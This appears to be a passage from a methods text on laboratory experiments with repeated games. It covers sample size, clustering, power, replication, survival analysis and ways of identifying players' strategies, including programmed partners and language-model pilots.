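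Swapping positions in the middle of a match can help separate the effect of unequal final earnings from the effect of inequality in each round. If the players of the Bonn game knew that they would exchange positions after round 20, two people who always cooperated would both average 10 points, so equal moves would also bring equal earnings. Each round would still be as unequal as before. If the announcement raised cooperation to the level of the equal games, the dispute over final earnings probably caused the earlier failures. If it didn't, players may have been reacting to the inequality in each round.

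Experimenters need to measure moves and earnings separately. In the Bonn game, a pair that equalises its earnings perfectly has a cooperation rate of only 87.5 per cent, while two players who always defect make the same moves. Reports should give each position's cooperation rate and earnings, and the pair's total earnings. Asking players which division they consider fair, before they know their positions, also helps. *Normative Disagreement and Public Good Provision in (Changing) Groups* describes an experiment that used people's views on fair contributions to form groups that agreed or disagreed. This tests the effect of disagreement more directly than changing the payoffs does.

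Experiments should vary payoffs and power separately. Suppose Ann receives twice as much money per point as Ben in the route game. If they alternate perfectly, she earns twice as much. To earn the same, they would have to give Ben the freeway in seven rounds out of twelve. An experimenter who counts only strict alternation as success would record that pair as a failure. A second treatment could keep the pay equal but let only one player pay to reduce the other's earnings. Two more could combine unequal pay with unequal power, letting only Ann make deductions in one and only Ben in the other. If Ben gets his extra turns only when he has the power to deduct, Ann's willingness to share depends on more than her idea of fairness.

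## How many pairs an experiment needs

The comparison of unequal pay and unequal power for Ann and Ben has four treatments, and each treatment needs its own pairs. The experimenter should choose the number of pairs before the first session. Counting decisions instead of pairs makes an experiment look far more informative than it is, since a laboratory can collect thousands of decisions in an afternoon.

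### What counts as one observation

The 24 pairs in the route experiment made 14,400 decisions over 300 rounds, but they provide only 24 independent observations of whether a pair learns to take turns. Once a pair is alternating steadily, a few rounds are enough to predict the rest, so the remaining rounds add almost nothing to what we know about how common turn-taking is.

Statisticians measure this likeness with the intraclass correlation, ρ, which is the share of all the variation in the data that comes from differences between pairs. When ρ is 0, two decisions by the same pair are no more alike than two decisions by different pairs. When ρ is 1, there is no variation within a pair at all. If each pair makes m decisions, the variance of the overall average (a measure of its uncertainty) is larger than it would be for independent decisions by a factor of

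1 + (m − 1)ρ.

This factor is the design effect. Dividing the number of decisions by it gives the number of independent decisions that would be equally informative. For 24 pairs, the results are:

| ρ | 30 rounds (1,440 decisions) | 300 rounds (14,400 decisions) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,440 | 14,400 |
| 0.01 | 906 | 2,060 |
| 0.1 | 209 | 236 |
| 0.5 | 47 | 48 |
| 1 | 24 | 24 |

When ρ is 0.1, playing ten times as many rounds raises the equivalent number only from 209 to 236, and it can't exceed 24/ρ, or 240, however long the match. Long matches give players time to discover turn-taking, but they can't replace additional pairs.

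The value of ρ depends on what the experimenter measures. Suppose that in the last 50 rounds the 17 successful pairs were always on different roads, and the other seven were on different roads in a fifth of the rounds. If the experimenter measured whether the players were on different roads, ρ would be 0.74, and the 1,200 rounds would give about as much information as 32 independent ones. The formula is only a guide, because it treats any two rounds of a match as equally alike, and neighbouring rounds usually resemble each other more than distant ones.

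Ignoring the correlation leads to false discoveries. Suppose two treatments have the same effect, with 600 decisions per pair and ρ at 0.1. A test that treats every decision as independent will give a significant difference about 80 per cent of the time, instead of the intended 5 per cent. The simplest remedy is to reduce each pair to one number, such as its total points or the round in which it began to take turns, and to analyse only those numbers.

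### When a whole session is one observation

When people change partners during a session, everyone's decisions become linked, so a session with 16 people and hundreds of decisions may supply only one independent observation. Fréchette (2012), in *Session-effects in the laboratory*, distinguishes two ways people in the same session can come to behave alike. Static effects come from something that stays the same throughout the session, such as the experimenter's manner, while dynamic effects come from what happens during it.

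Fréchette's example of a dynamic effect is a coordination game that Van Huyck and colleagues published in 1991. Each player chose a number from 1 to 7, and payoffs depended on the player's own choice and the group's median choice. The median in round 1 differed between sessions, but in all 12 sessions it stayed the same for the next nine rounds. In 11 of the 12 sessions, every player was choosing that median by round 10. A researcher who wants to know where groups settle in this game has 12 observations, however many people took part.

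Many experimenters therefore average the results of each session and analyse the averages. Fréchette warns that this can make differences between treatments harder to detect. He imagines two treatments with four sessions each, 16 people per session and ten repetitions, which makes 1,280 decisions but only eight averages. If the averages vary as much as the separate decisions do, a difference must be more than 15 times as large to reach significance.

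That figure overstates the disadvantage of averaging by session, because session averages vary as much as single decisions only if everyone in a session behaves alike, and then the test on separate decisions would be invalid anyway. If all 1,280 decisions were independent, averaging by session would raise the smallest significant difference by only about 25 per cent.

An experiment also needs a minimum number of sessions. Researchers often compare treatments using a rank test, which uses only the order of the session averages. A p-value is the probability of a difference at least as large as the observed one if the treatments do not differ. With three sessions per treatment, the lowest possible two-sided p-value is 0.10, even if every session average in one treatment is higher than every session average in the other. With four, it is 0.03. An experimenter who plans to use this test at the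 usual 5 per cent level therefore needs at least four sessions per treatment.

Splitting each session into small groups that change partners only among themselves produces more independent observations, but it can also change the behaviour. Fréchette simulated players who choose option B only if they expect more than 60 per cent of others to choose it. In a very large population, everyone ends up choosing A. In round 10, 2 per cent of choices were still B in sessions of 16, compared with 17 per cent in groups of four. A few early choices have more influence in a small group, which makes it less like the large population that the experiment is supposed to represent.

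*Clustering Standard Errors at the "Session" Level* argues instead that the design of the experiment should determine whether uncertainty is calculated by session, by participant or by group. It points out that calculating it by session can produce smaller margins of error than the other two methods, and so can cause false discoveries. This disagreement matters most when players change partners.

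When partners stay together, as in the route experiment, only static effects can link different pairs, and Fréchette found it hard to think of large ones that a careful experimenter would miss. Two pairs played at a time in that experiment, so if the correlation between them was 0.1, the 24 pairs gave about as much information as 22 independent ones. Assigning pairs to treatments at random within each session also helps, because anything peculiar to the session then affects both treatments.

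### What 17 successes out of 24 establish

Seventeen of the 24 pairs, or 71 per cent, learned to take turns. Another 24 pairs from the same population would probably have produced a different rate. A 95 per cent confidence interval gives a range of plausible true rates, calculated by a method that captures the true rate in about 95 experiments out of 100. The Wilson method, a common choice for small samples, gives an interval of 51 to 85 per cent here.

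The more cautious Clopper-Pearson method gives 49 to 87 per cent, so the experiment falls just short of establishing that most pairs succeed. If the true rate were exactly one half, 17 or more pairs out of 24 would still succeed in about one experiment in 31. The table uses the cautious method:

| Successful pairs | Observed rate | 95% interval for the true rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 of 1 | 100% | 2.5% to 100% |
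| 4 of 6 | 67% | 22% to 96% |
| 0 of 24 | 0% | 0% to 14% |
| 17 of 24 | 71% | 49% to 87% |
| 68 of 96 | 71% | 61% to 80% |

The row for a single pair shows how weak Flood and Dresher's experiment is as evidence of how often pairs cooperate. If only 2.5 per cent of pairs would ever cooperate, an experimenter who tested one pair would still have a 1 in 40 chance of seeing cooperation. Six pairs, which fill the 12-seat laboratory once, are not much better. An experimenter needs about 80 pairs to estimate a rate near 71 per cent to within ten percentage points either way, and about 320 to estimate it to within five.

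These intervals account only for the chance selection of pairs, not for differences between these players and people elsewhere or for the hint that some pairs received.

### How large a difference the experiment can detect

Comparing two treatments takes more pairs than estimating one rate, because both rates are uncertain. Researchers usually aim for a power of 80 per cent at the 5 per cent significance level. If the true success rates are p₁ and p₂, the number of pairs needed in each treatment is approximately

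n = 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)².

The constant 7.85 is the square of 1.96 + 0.84, where 1.96 comes from the significance level and 0.84 from the power. The table assumes that 71 per cent of control pairs succeed and that the other treatment lowers the rate:

| Success rate in the other treatment | Gap in percentage points | Pairs per treatment | Sessions of six pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
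| 33% | 38 | 24 | 8 |
| 41% | 30 | 40 | 14 |
| 51% | 20 | 90 | 30 |
| 56% | 15 | 158 | 53 |
| 61% | 10 | 349 | 117 |

At about 350 euros per session, detecting a gap of 38 points would cost 2,800 euros, and detecting a gap of 15 points would cost about 18,500. The smaller gap would still be important, because it would mean that the treatment had caused roughly one in five otherwise successful pairs to fail. An experiment with two groups of 24 pairs would usually fail to detect it, so a result of "no significant difference" at that size doesn't show that the treatment had no effect.

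The success rate cannot rise above 100 per cent, which limits how large an improvement can be. With 24 pairs per treatment, a clearer screen or a hint would have to raise the success rate from 71 to about 98 per cent for the experiment to have 80 per cent power. An experimenter who hopes to show an improvement should therefore first make the control condition harder, perhaps by shortening the match.

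The calculation also assumes one planned comparison. Four treatments can be compared two at a time in six ways, and if none of the treatments has any effect, the chance that at least one comparison looks significant is about 20 per cent. An experimenter who checks the results after each of five equal batches of pairs, and stops as soon as they are significant, has about a 14 per cent chance of a false discovery. The plan should therefore specify the main comparison and the final number of pairs.

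### Pairs that run out of time

Counting successes leaves out when they happened. A pair that began to take turns in round 20 counts the same as one that began in round 270, and a pair that would have begun in round 310 if the experiment had continued counts as a failure.

Medical researchers have the same problem when some patients are still alive at the end of a trial, and they handle it with survival analysis. A pair that has not begun to take turns by round 300 is "censored", meaning we know only that its waiting time is longer than 300 rounds.

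Averaging only the pairs that start lasting turn-taking, or counting each failed pair's wait as the full length of the experiment, underestimates the average wait. Suppose that every pair that has not yet started has the same chance of starting in each round. If 71 per cent of pairs start within 300 rounds, that chance is about 1 in 244, so the average wait is about 244 rounds. Averaging only the successful pairs gives about 120 rounds, and recording 300 for every failed pair gives about 173.

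The standard method, the Kaplan-Meier estimate, uses the data from each pair for as long as the experimenter observed it. In a hypothetical experiment with ten pairs, four start taking turns by round 100, a computer failure ends the match for two others in round 150, and two of the remaining four start later. After round 100, 60 per cent of the pairs are still not taking turns. Half of the pairs still under observation after the failure go on to do so, so the estimated share not taking turns at the end is half of 60 per cent, or 30 per cent, and the estimated success rate is 70 per cent. Counting the two interrupted pairs as failures would give 60 per cent, and leaving them out would give 75 per cent. The same method would be needed if matches ended at random and different pairs stopped at different times.

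The timing of success also helps in comparing treatments. A log-rank test checks whether one treatment produced more successes than expected, given how many pairs in each treatment had not yet succeeded at the time of each success. Suppose a treatment doubles the chance of starting in each round, which would raise the success rate after 300 rounds from 71 to 91 per cent. With 24 pairs per treatment, comparing the two success rates has a power of about 48 per cent, while the log-rank test has about 58 per cent. To reach 80 per cent power, the log-rank test needs about 40 pairs per treatment instead of 52.

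For this purpose, the definition of "lasting turn-taking" must not depend on how the match ends. It could be 20 successive rounds of alternation, with the success dated to the first of them. A pair that starts alternating after round 281 then cannot qualify, so the experimenter should treat it as censored at round 281.

Survival analysis can't show whether the remaining pairs would ever have succeeded. A player who will never leave the freeway and one who needs another hundred rounds look the same at round 300. But if hardly any pairs begin to succeed during the last hundred rounds, the remaining pairs are more likely to have a lasting obstacle.

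### Simulating the experiment first

Formulas for power work for simple comparisons, but a real design may have random endings, unequal switching rates and several pairs per session. An experimenter can then estimate power by running the experiment many times on a computer:

1. Write a program that creates artificial pairs. Give each pair two switching rates, r₁ and r₂, and a chance of r₁r₂/2 of a cooperative episode in each round. Draw the number of episodes it needs from the curve that Helbing and colleagues fitted to their successful pairs.
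2. Build in the smallest effect that would matter, such as a 20 per cent increase in both switching rates.
3. Analyse the artificial data with exactly the test planned for the real data, and record whether the result is significant.
4. Repeat this 10,000 times. The share of significant results is the power, with a margin of error of about one percentage point.
5. Remove the effect and run everything again. If much more than 5 per cent of the results are still significant, the test is unsound, perhaps because it treats related decisions as independent.

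The assumptions in the program are guesses, so the experimenter should try several sets. Writing the assumptions down is also useful because the experimenter has to specify how the treatment is supposed to work. The statistician Andrew Gelman tells students and colleagues to "never collect data before doing a simulation study first", he writes in a reply printed with *Type S and M errors as a "rhetorical tool"* (Lakens, 2025).

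Artificial players can also help experimenters choose payoffs. Schaefer had simple learning programs play prisoner's dilemmas like those in Dal Bó and Fréchette's pooled data, and the programs' cooperation rates correlated with people's at above 0.8. Such programs could help identify conditions where cooperation is likely to be rare or common. But the comparison doesn't show whether they can predict turn-taking, because none of those games called for it.

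Language models can read the same instructions as people, which makes them more attractive for a pilot, but they have been doubtful substitutes for people in games that require turn-taking. In *Playing repeated games with large language models* (2025), Akata, Schulz and colleagues found that GPT-4 did well in games of the prisoner's dilemma family, though it was unforgiving after a single defection. In Battle of the Sexes, it failed to coordinate with a partner who simply alternated between the two options, but it did better when asked to predict the partner's move before choosing its own. Newer models may behave quite differently.

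A pilot with language models can reveal ambiguous instructions and software errors, but researchers shouldn't use it to set the expected effect size. Running one model a thousand times does not produce a thousand independent players. If the correlation between runs of the same model is 0.5, the design effect is about 500, so a thousand runs are equivalent to about two independent players.

### Why small experiments exaggerate

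A small experiment that finds a significant difference will usually overestimate its size. Suppose a treatment lowers the success rate by 15 points, from 71 to 56 per cent, and the experimenter tests 24 pairs in each condition. The observed gap then has a standard error (its typical distance from the true gap) of about 14 points, and it must be nearly twice that, or about 27 points, to be significant. An accurate result of 15 points would therefore not be significant, and any significant result in the right direction would be at least almost double the true gap.

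In *Beyond Power Calculations*, Gelman and Carlin (2014) define the exaggeration ratio as the average factor by which significant results overstate the true effect. In this example the power is 19 per cent and the ratio is 2.3, so the significant estimates average about 34 points. With 158 pairs per treatment, the power is 80 per cent and the ratio falls to 1.12. Gelman and Carlin find that exaggeration becomes a problem when power is below 50 per cent. Below 10 per cent, a significant result also has a substantial chance of having the wrong sign.

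Whether a sample is too small depends on the size of the effect. A 2007 paper, for example, used a survey of 2,972 people to argue that attractive parents have more daughters. It reported a difference of 8 percentage points with a standard error of 3.3. Other research suggests that any real difference would be well under 1 point. Even if it were a full point, statistically significant estimates from a survey of this size would exaggerate the difference by a factor of eight on average, and 19 per cent of them would have the wrong sign.

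The effect size used in a power calculation has to come from outside the study. If an experimenter runs a small pilot, sees a gap of 38 points and plans for that gap, the main experiment will have 24 pairs per treatment. If the true gap is 15 points, this experiment will probably fail to detect it. Gelman and Carlin also warn against using the smallest effect that would be important, because the true effect may be smaller still. It is safer to calculate power for several possible effect sizes.

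Lakens considers this approach's calculation of wrong-direction errors incoherent and would rather teach researchers about the critical effect size, the smallest observed effect that can be significant. In the route example it is 27 points. Gelman still recommends his own measures, but both agree that selecting significant results from small studies inflates effects. The critical effect size is easier to use than Gelman's measures for choosing a sample size. If it is larger than any effect that seems plausible, the experiment needs more pairs.

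### What happened when researchers repeated experiments

Camerer, Dreber and colleagues (2016), in *Evaluating replicability of laboratory experiments in economics*, repeated 18 experiments that two leading journals had published between 2011 and 2014. They posted their plans in advance and used samples large enough for at least 90 per cent power if the original effect sizes were correct. Eleven of the 18 replications found a significant effect in the same direction. On average, the new effects were 66 per cent as large as the originals.

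The sample included three experiments on cooperation or punishment in repeated games. For each, the replicators tested one comparison:

- For *A Continuous Dilemma*, by Friedman and Oprea, they tested whether people cooperate more when they can change their choice at any moment during a minute than when the minute has eight rounds.
- For *Slow to Anger and Fast to Forgive*, they tested whether people who play with noise cooperate more when cooperation can be an equilibrium.
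- For Ambrus and Greiner (2012), in *Imperfect Public Monitoring with Costly Punishment*, they tested whether the option to punish lowers net earnings when players can't be sure what others have contributed.

The result from Fudenberg and colleagues was among the 11 successes, but the replication compared only the treatments in which cooperating gave the partner 3 and 4 points. It did not test who forgives or whether forgiving players earn more, so it adds little support for those findings.

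Camerer and colleagues describe four of the seven failed replications as having effects close to zero and the other three as relatively close to succeeding. Only one of the eight studies with an original p-value below 0.01 failed to replicate, compared with six of the other ten. Studies with more participants also tended to replicate better.

Some replications may have failed because they had too little power. If a true effect is only two thirds of the published size, a replication planned for 90 per cent power has about 57 per cent. A replicator should therefore plan for a smaller effect than the published one. The success rate of 61 per cent is also imprecise because it comes from only 18 experiments. Its 95 per cent interval is 36 to 86 per cent.

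A 2006 experiment on punishment with only seven groups found an effect that later held up in most of the laboratories that repeated it. The experiment had 84 participants in groups of 12, all in one laboratory, and found that groups whose members could reward and punish each other grew larger and did better than groups without those options. *The competitive advantage of sanctioning institutions revisited* (Lo Iacono, Przepiorka and colleagues, 2023) reports a replication in seven European laboratories. In five of them, the replication met every criterion the researchers had set in advance. In the other two, the results were weaker but pointed the same way.

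*Investigating the replicability of the social and behavioural sciences* (2026) reports a much larger project, which retested 274 claims from 164 papers and replicated 151 of the claims (55 per cent). The median effect size, measured as a correlation, was 0.25 in the original studies and 0.10 in the replications. Some decline was to be expected, because the project tested only positive results. Few of these claims are likely to concern repeated games, so the success rate is a poor guide to whether a particular experiment on cooperation would replicate. The decline in effect size is more relevant, because selecting significant results inflates reported effects in any field.

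### When a few pairs are enough

Small samples have long been accepted in research on perception, where a few people may each make thousands of judgements. *Small is Beautiful* (Philip Smith and Daniel Little, 2018) defends this practice, arguing that each participant can serve as a separate replication of the experiment if measured precisely. An average over many people who each made a few noisy choices may not describe any of them.

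Their argument applies well to some questions about pairs. A long match with a single pair is enough to show beyond reasonable doubt that those two players are taking turns on purpose. If two players on different roads chose by tossing coins, they would alternate perfectly for the next 20 rounds about once in a trillion attempts.

A few pairs can also test an effect that should appear in every pair, provided each pair experiences both conditions. This is the case in the experiment where a computer withholds the option to punish after a random half of the missed turns. Each pair is compared with itself, so differences between patient and impatient pairs do not obscure the effect. If the option had no effect, all six pairs in an experiment would change in the same direction only once in 32 experiments on average. Even if all six did so, the 95 per cent confidence interval for the share of pairs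 that respond this way would be wide, from 54 to 100 per cent.

An experiment needs few pairs to detect a large predicted difference, even when each pair experiences only one condition. In Dal Bó and Fréchette's pooled data, 14 per cent of people cooperated at the start of the seventh match when cooperation could not be an equilibrium, and 56 per cent when it was risk dominant. Detecting a gap that large takes only about 17 independent observations per treatment. But people who have already changed partners six times are not independent observations, so each treatment would need more than 17 people.

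The defence of small samples is weakest for experiments on the discovery of turn-taking. A pair can discover it only once, so an experimenter cannot compare the same pair with and without a hint. More rounds don't help either, because each pair still provides only one success or failure. An experiment on punishment can use few pairs if each faces many missed turns, but one on discovery needs many pairs.

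## Finding out which strategies the players used

Testing more pairs gives a better estimate of how often people cooperate, but does not show what keeps them cooperating. That depends on their strategies, including what they would do after sequences of moves that never occur. A strategy for ten rounds specifies 1,023 decisions, and a match shows only ten of them.

### What a single defection reveals

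Suppose Ann and Ben play a prisoner's dilemma and both cooperate for ten rounds. Ann may be playing grim, in which she would defect in every round after Ben's first defection, or tit-for-tat, in which she would copy Ben's previous move, or she may cooperate whatever Ben does. All three strategies produce the same ten choices.

Now suppose that Ben defects in round 5 and cooperates in every other round. If Ann makes no mistakes, these are her choices (C for cooperate and D for defect):

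| Ann's strategy | Rounds 1–5 | Round 6 | Round 7 | Rounds 8–10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always cooperate | C | C | C | C |
| Tit-for-tat | C | D | C | C |
| Grim | C | D | D | D |
| Punish for two rounds | C | D | D | C |
| Win-stay, lose-shift | C | D | D | D |
| Tit-for-two-tats | C | C | C | C |

Ann's move in round 6 shows whether she punishes at all, and her move in round 7 shows whether she is playing tit-for-tat or grim. Round 7 distinguishes the two strategies only because Ben went back to cooperating in round 6. If he had kept defecting, Ann would have defected in round 7 under either strategy.

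Some strategies would still look the same in this record. Win-stay, lose-shift differs from grim only in returning to cooperation after both players have defected in the same round. Tit-for-two-tats looks the same as unconditional cooperation unless Ben defects twice in a row. Ann could also make a mistake in round 6 or 7, so an experimenter needs to see how she responds to several defections.

In the route game, a missed turn can also reveal a player's strategy. Suppose Ben stays on the freeway when it is his turn to take the side road, and makes up for it in the next round. Ann may ignore the lapse and keep alternating, wait for Ben to take the side road and then resume, or stay on the freeway for good. If they alternate perfectly for 80 rounds, their play provides no evidence about which she would do.

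Players have the same problem when they try to work out each other's strategies. *Observing the Strategies Subjects Identify from Choice Data* reports an experiment in which people built models of strategies to fit records of play. When several strategies fitted equally well, people tended to infer one that punishes. So Ben may keep cooperating because he fears a punishment that Ann would never carry out.

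Romero and Rosokha (2023) distinguish between inferring strategies from players' choices and asking players for their strategies. Experimenters can also have players think aloud, or pair them with partners programmed to create histories of play missing from the data.

### Fitting a list of strategies to the choices

The usual way to infer strategies is to estimate what share of players uses each strategy on a fixed list. In its simplest form, the method has four steps:

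1. Choose the list. Dal Bó and Fréchette used always defect and the first five strategies in the table above.
2. For each player and each strategy, count the choices that match what the strategy would have done after the same history, and those that don't.
3. Assume that players depart from their strategy by mistake with probability ε. A record with m matches and n mismatches then has probability (1 − ε)ᵐεⁿ under that strategy.
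4. For each player, average these probabilities over the list, weighting each strategy by its share of the population. Multiply the results for all players, and find the shares and the value of ε that make the product as large as possible. This is maximum-likelihood estimation.

Suppose Ann's choices exactly match those of tit-for-tat in the table, and ε is 0.05. Her record has probability 0.60 under tit-for-tat, 0.03 under always cooperate (one mismatch) and 0.000005 under grim (four mismatches). This is strong evidence against grim, but Ann could still be following always cooperate and have slipped once. If Ben had never defected, the probability would be 0.60 under all three strategies. The data then could not show how to divide the players among the three strategies, although the computer program would still report some division.

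Dal Bó and Fréchette applied a method of this kind to the experiment in which they varied the reward for joint cooperation, R, and the continuation probability, δ. They used only matches that started after 110 interactions, when behaviour had probably settled, and assumed that players did not change strategy between matches. These are the estimated shares in per cent:

| | δ = 1/2, R = 32 | δ = 1/2, R = 40 | δ = 1/2, R = 48 | δ = 3/4, R = 32 | δ = 3/4, R = 40 | δ = 3/4, R = 48 |
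|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always defect | 92 | 78 | 53 | 65 | 11 | 0 |
| Always cooperate | 0 | 8 | 7 | 0 | 30 | 8 |
| Grim | 0 | 4 | 0 | 0 | 27 | 12 |
| Tit-for-tat | 8 | 10 | 38 | 35 | 33 | 56 |
| Win-stay, lose-shift | 0 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Punish for two rounds | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 24 |

Two strategies, always defect and tit-for-tat, account for 80 per cent of the data. Dal Bó and Fréchette tested the hypothesis that players used only these two, and could not reject it at the 5 per cent level in any treatment.

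That test was weak, however. When δ was 3/4 and R was 40, it did not reject the hypothesis even though the estimated shares of other strategies added up to 56 per cent. The cooperative strategies together had a share of 89 per cent there, with a standard error of about 10 points, but the standard errors for tit-for-tat and grim separately were 19 and 20 points. The data show much more clearly how many people were willing to cooperate than how they would have punished.

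Short matches are part of the reason strategies are hard to identify. Tit-for-tat and grim differ only after a partner has defected and then returned to cooperation, so telling them apart takes at least three rounds. Only 56 per cent of matches reach a third round when δ is 3/4, and 25 per cent when it is 1/2. If the partner always defects, the two strategies produce the same choices however long the match lasts.

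If a player's strategy is missing from the list, the method attributes the player's choices to the most similar strategies on the list or to mistakes. Tit-for-two-tats was not on Dal Bó and Fréchette's list, so a player who followed it against Ben would have looked like an unconditional cooperator. In the route game, two tit-for-tat players can also alternate perfectly, so an analyst who lists only the six standard strategies would report tit-for-tat and miss turn-taking.

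In a small sample, a strategy can have an estimated share of zero even if some people use it. If 5 per cent of people use it, a sample of 40 players has a 13 per cent chance of including none of them. Mistakes can also be hard to tell from strategy. The article on *stratEst*, a software package for these estimates, describes extensions that give each player a separate error rate or use players' characteristics to help explain their strategies. These extensions are useful in large data sets, but they add unknowns to estimate, which is a problem in a small one.

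In *Inferring Strategies from Observations in Long Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma Experiments*, Montero-Porras, Grujić and colleagues (2022) identified players' strategies without starting from a fixed list. In their experiment, 92 people played 100 rounds with the same partner and 96 others changed partners every round. The researchers grouped players first by how often each combination of choices had occurred, and then by how the players had responded to each one. They described each group with a hidden Markov model, in which players move between unobserved states, each with its own pattern of responses.

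Researchers using this method found behaviour resembling always cooperate, always defect, tit-for-tat and win-stay, lose-shift among people with fixed partners, although Dal Bó and Fréchette estimated that almost no players used win-stay, lose-shift. Montero-Porras and colleagues conclude that experiments with fewer than 25 rounds mostly capture people learning the game. If so, an estimate from a short match may describe behaviour that would change with more play.

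But grouping players by what happened to them will probably put someone whose partner always cooperated in a cooperative group, whether or not they would have punished a defection. A flexible model can find unexpected patterns in the choices players made, but it can't show how they would have responded to histories that never occurred.

### Asking players to build their strategies

An experimenter can ask for those responses directly. In *The Evolution of Cooperation*, Romero and Rosokha (2017) had students build strategies from if-then rules, and these strategies then made the students' choices for them. Each rule pairs a sequence of recent outcomes with the choice that should follow it. The longest rule that fits the history applies, or a default rule if none fits.

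Tit-for-tat takes four rules in this system. Two are for cooperating, one in the first round and one by default. The other two are for defecting after the other player defects, one for each choice the player could have made in that round. Grim needs only three rules: cooperate first, cooperate after both players cooperate, and otherwise defect. Two players with different strategies would now be easy to tell apart even if both cooperated throughout, because the researcher can read the rules that never came into play.

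This method requires long preparation. Instructions and a quiz took about 35 of the 90 minutes, and students then had ten minutes to build their first strategy. The quiz paid $10 for answering all ten questions correctly and nothing otherwise. Romero and Rosokha recruited 138 students but analysed only 74, all of whom had passed the quiz. This made it more likely that the rules expressed what the students intended, but students who pass may also play differently from those who fail.

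Students could revise their rules during a match for free in one treatment and for a fee in the other. They had the same opportunity to prepare in both, so the fee should not have mattered if they had started with complete plans. But students revised their rules even when they had to pay. Cooperation was higher when revisions were free, and cooperative strategies became more common over time only in that treatment. So at least some players started without a complete strategy and worked it out as they played. A researcher who asks for a full plan may get answers to questions that the player would not otherwise have considered.

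It is easier to let people choose a strategy from a menu, as Dal Bó and Fréchette did in an experiment published in 2019. According to Montero-Porras and colleagues, people preferred strategies such as always defect, tit-for-tat and grim, and did not use win-stay, lose-shift. This supports the earlier estimates from choices. But a menu has the same weakness as a fixed list, since nobody can choose a strategy that isn't on it. In an experiment on how people discover turn-taking, a menu that included it would also reveal it to them.

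### Having players think aloud

The comments by Alchian and Williams revealed motives that their choices alone would not have shown. Psychologists now collect such evidence by recording people as they think aloud.

In *Persistence or decay of strategic asymmetric dominance in repeated dyadic games?*, Colman, Pulford and Crombie (2025) had 30 pairs play 50 rounds of each of three games, and another 30 pairs play simpler versions. These 60 pairs played in silence. Eight other people thought aloud while playing two of the games, and six of them produced usable recordings.

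Speakers in the recordings gave different reasons for similar choices. Some wanted a safe option or equal earnings, while one chose an option because "we either don't win anything or I win more than them". In one game, each player preferred a different equilibrium, so taking turns between the two would have evened out their earnings, but none of the six mentioned doing this. Colman and colleagues suggest that players were more drawn to an option that was always better than one of the others. But if one person in five would normally think of taking turns, there is still a 26 per cent chance that none of six would.

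The method assumes that people know their reasons and can put them into words without changing how they play. In these recordings, players gave no clear reason for many of their choices. Speaking also takes time. Sessions of 100 rounds lasted about an hour, or 36 seconds per round including instructions, compared with about 12 seconds for the silent pairs. At 36 seconds per round, 300 rounds of the route game would take three hours.

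### Robots that never forgive

Researchers can use programmed partners to see how people respond when they know the other player's strategy. In the experiment by Duffy and colleagues, people knew they were facing a robot that followed grim. Each player got 75 points if both cooperated and 30 if both defected. If only one defected, the defector got 120 points and the cooperator got 15.

People also knew the continuation probability, δ, which varied between matches. Against this robot, a player who cares about average earnings should always cooperate when δ is above 0.5 and always defect when it is below. Players didn't need to guess what the robot would do and had no obvious reason to be kind to it.

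| | Students | Online workers | Students with mostly longer matches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Played correctly in every round of every match | 2% | 1% | 3% |
| Played correctly at least about 95% of the time | 5% | 3% | 8% |
| Cooperated at least once after defecting | 52% | 54% | 40% |
| Did this in three or more matches | 24% | 30% | 34% |

Cooperating after defecting is a mistake here, because the robot will never cooperate again and the player gives up 15 points each time. But players did respond to δ. Among the first group of students, cooperation in round 1 rose from 10 per cent when δ was 0.1 to 76 per cent when it was 0.7. This response was much stronger than in experiments where people play each other, probably because players didn't have to worry about what their partner would do.

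Many people also began by cooperating and defected later. They couldn't have been punishing the robot, which never defects first. Duffy and colleagues think these players were trying to guess the last round, and the players did this more as they gained experience. Guessing doesn't help when the chance of another round is constant. With δ at 0.7, a player can expect 250 points from any round onwards by continuing to cooperate, and 190 by defecting.

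Duffy and colleagues note that other researchers had treated a defection straight after joint cooperation as a mistake in carrying out a strategy. The defection may instead be deliberate, and researchers who infer strategies from human pairs would miss this if their list of possible strategies didn't include one that defects at that point.

However, a grim robot can't show whether a person would follow grim or tit-for-tat, because the robot never defects against someone who cooperates. To tell the two strategies apart, the robot has to defect once and then return to cooperation, as Ben did.

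Experimenters have not always been as open about their programs. Duffy and colleagues describe a 1978 experiment by Roth and Murnighan in which people knew their opponent was programmed but didn't know its strategy. In a 1983 experiment, Roth and Murnighan told people they would face a different individual in each session, but they always played against the experimenter. Today's rules against deception would rule out that design.

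### Extortionate and generous programs

Players' beliefs about their partner can reverse a result. In 2012 William Press and Freeman Dyson described strategies for the repeated prisoner's dilemma that let one player fix the relationship between both players' long-run scores, whatever the other player does. An extortionate strategy of this kind makes cooperation profitable for the other player but gives most of the gain to the player using it.

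Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2016), in *Extortion can outperform generosity in the iterated prisoner's dilemma*, programmed one extortionate and one generous strategy. Joint cooperation paid 3 points each and joint defection 1, while a lone defector got 5 and the cooperator got nothing. The programs cooperated with these probabilities:

| What happened in the last round | Extortionate program | Generous program |
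|---|---|---|
| Both cooperated | 69% | 100% |
| Only the program cooperated | 0% | 18% |
| Only the person cooperated | 54% | 100% |
| Both defected | 0% | 36% |

Someone who always cooperates with the extortionate program averages 1.91 points per round, and the program averages 3.73. If the person always defects, both average about 1 point. Cooperating therefore nearly doubles the person's earnings, but it increases the program's earnings by three times as many points. When a person always cooperates with the generous program, both average 3 points.

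In a 60-round experiment by Hilbe and two co-authors in 2014, the generous program earned more than the extortionate one, and people cooperated only half as often with the extortionate program. But they did not know they were playing against a program, so they may have been refusing to let another person exploit them. They may also have had too little time to discover that cooperating would earn them more.

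Wang and colleagues varied both conditions, with 32 people facing each program in each of four settings:

| Told that the partner was a program? | Rounds | Which program earned more | Cooperation with the extortionate program over time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | 500 | Extortionate | Rose |
| Yes | 60 | No significant difference | No clear trend |
| No | 500 | Generous | Fell |
| No | 60 | Generous | No clear trend |

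Extortion worked only when people knew about the program and had 500 rounds to learn. In that setting, the extortionate program averaged 2.94 points and the generous one 2.26. Cooperation with the extortionate program rose from 56 per cent in the first 100 rounds to 76 per cent in the last 100. When people didn't know about the program, the extortionate one did worse with more rounds.

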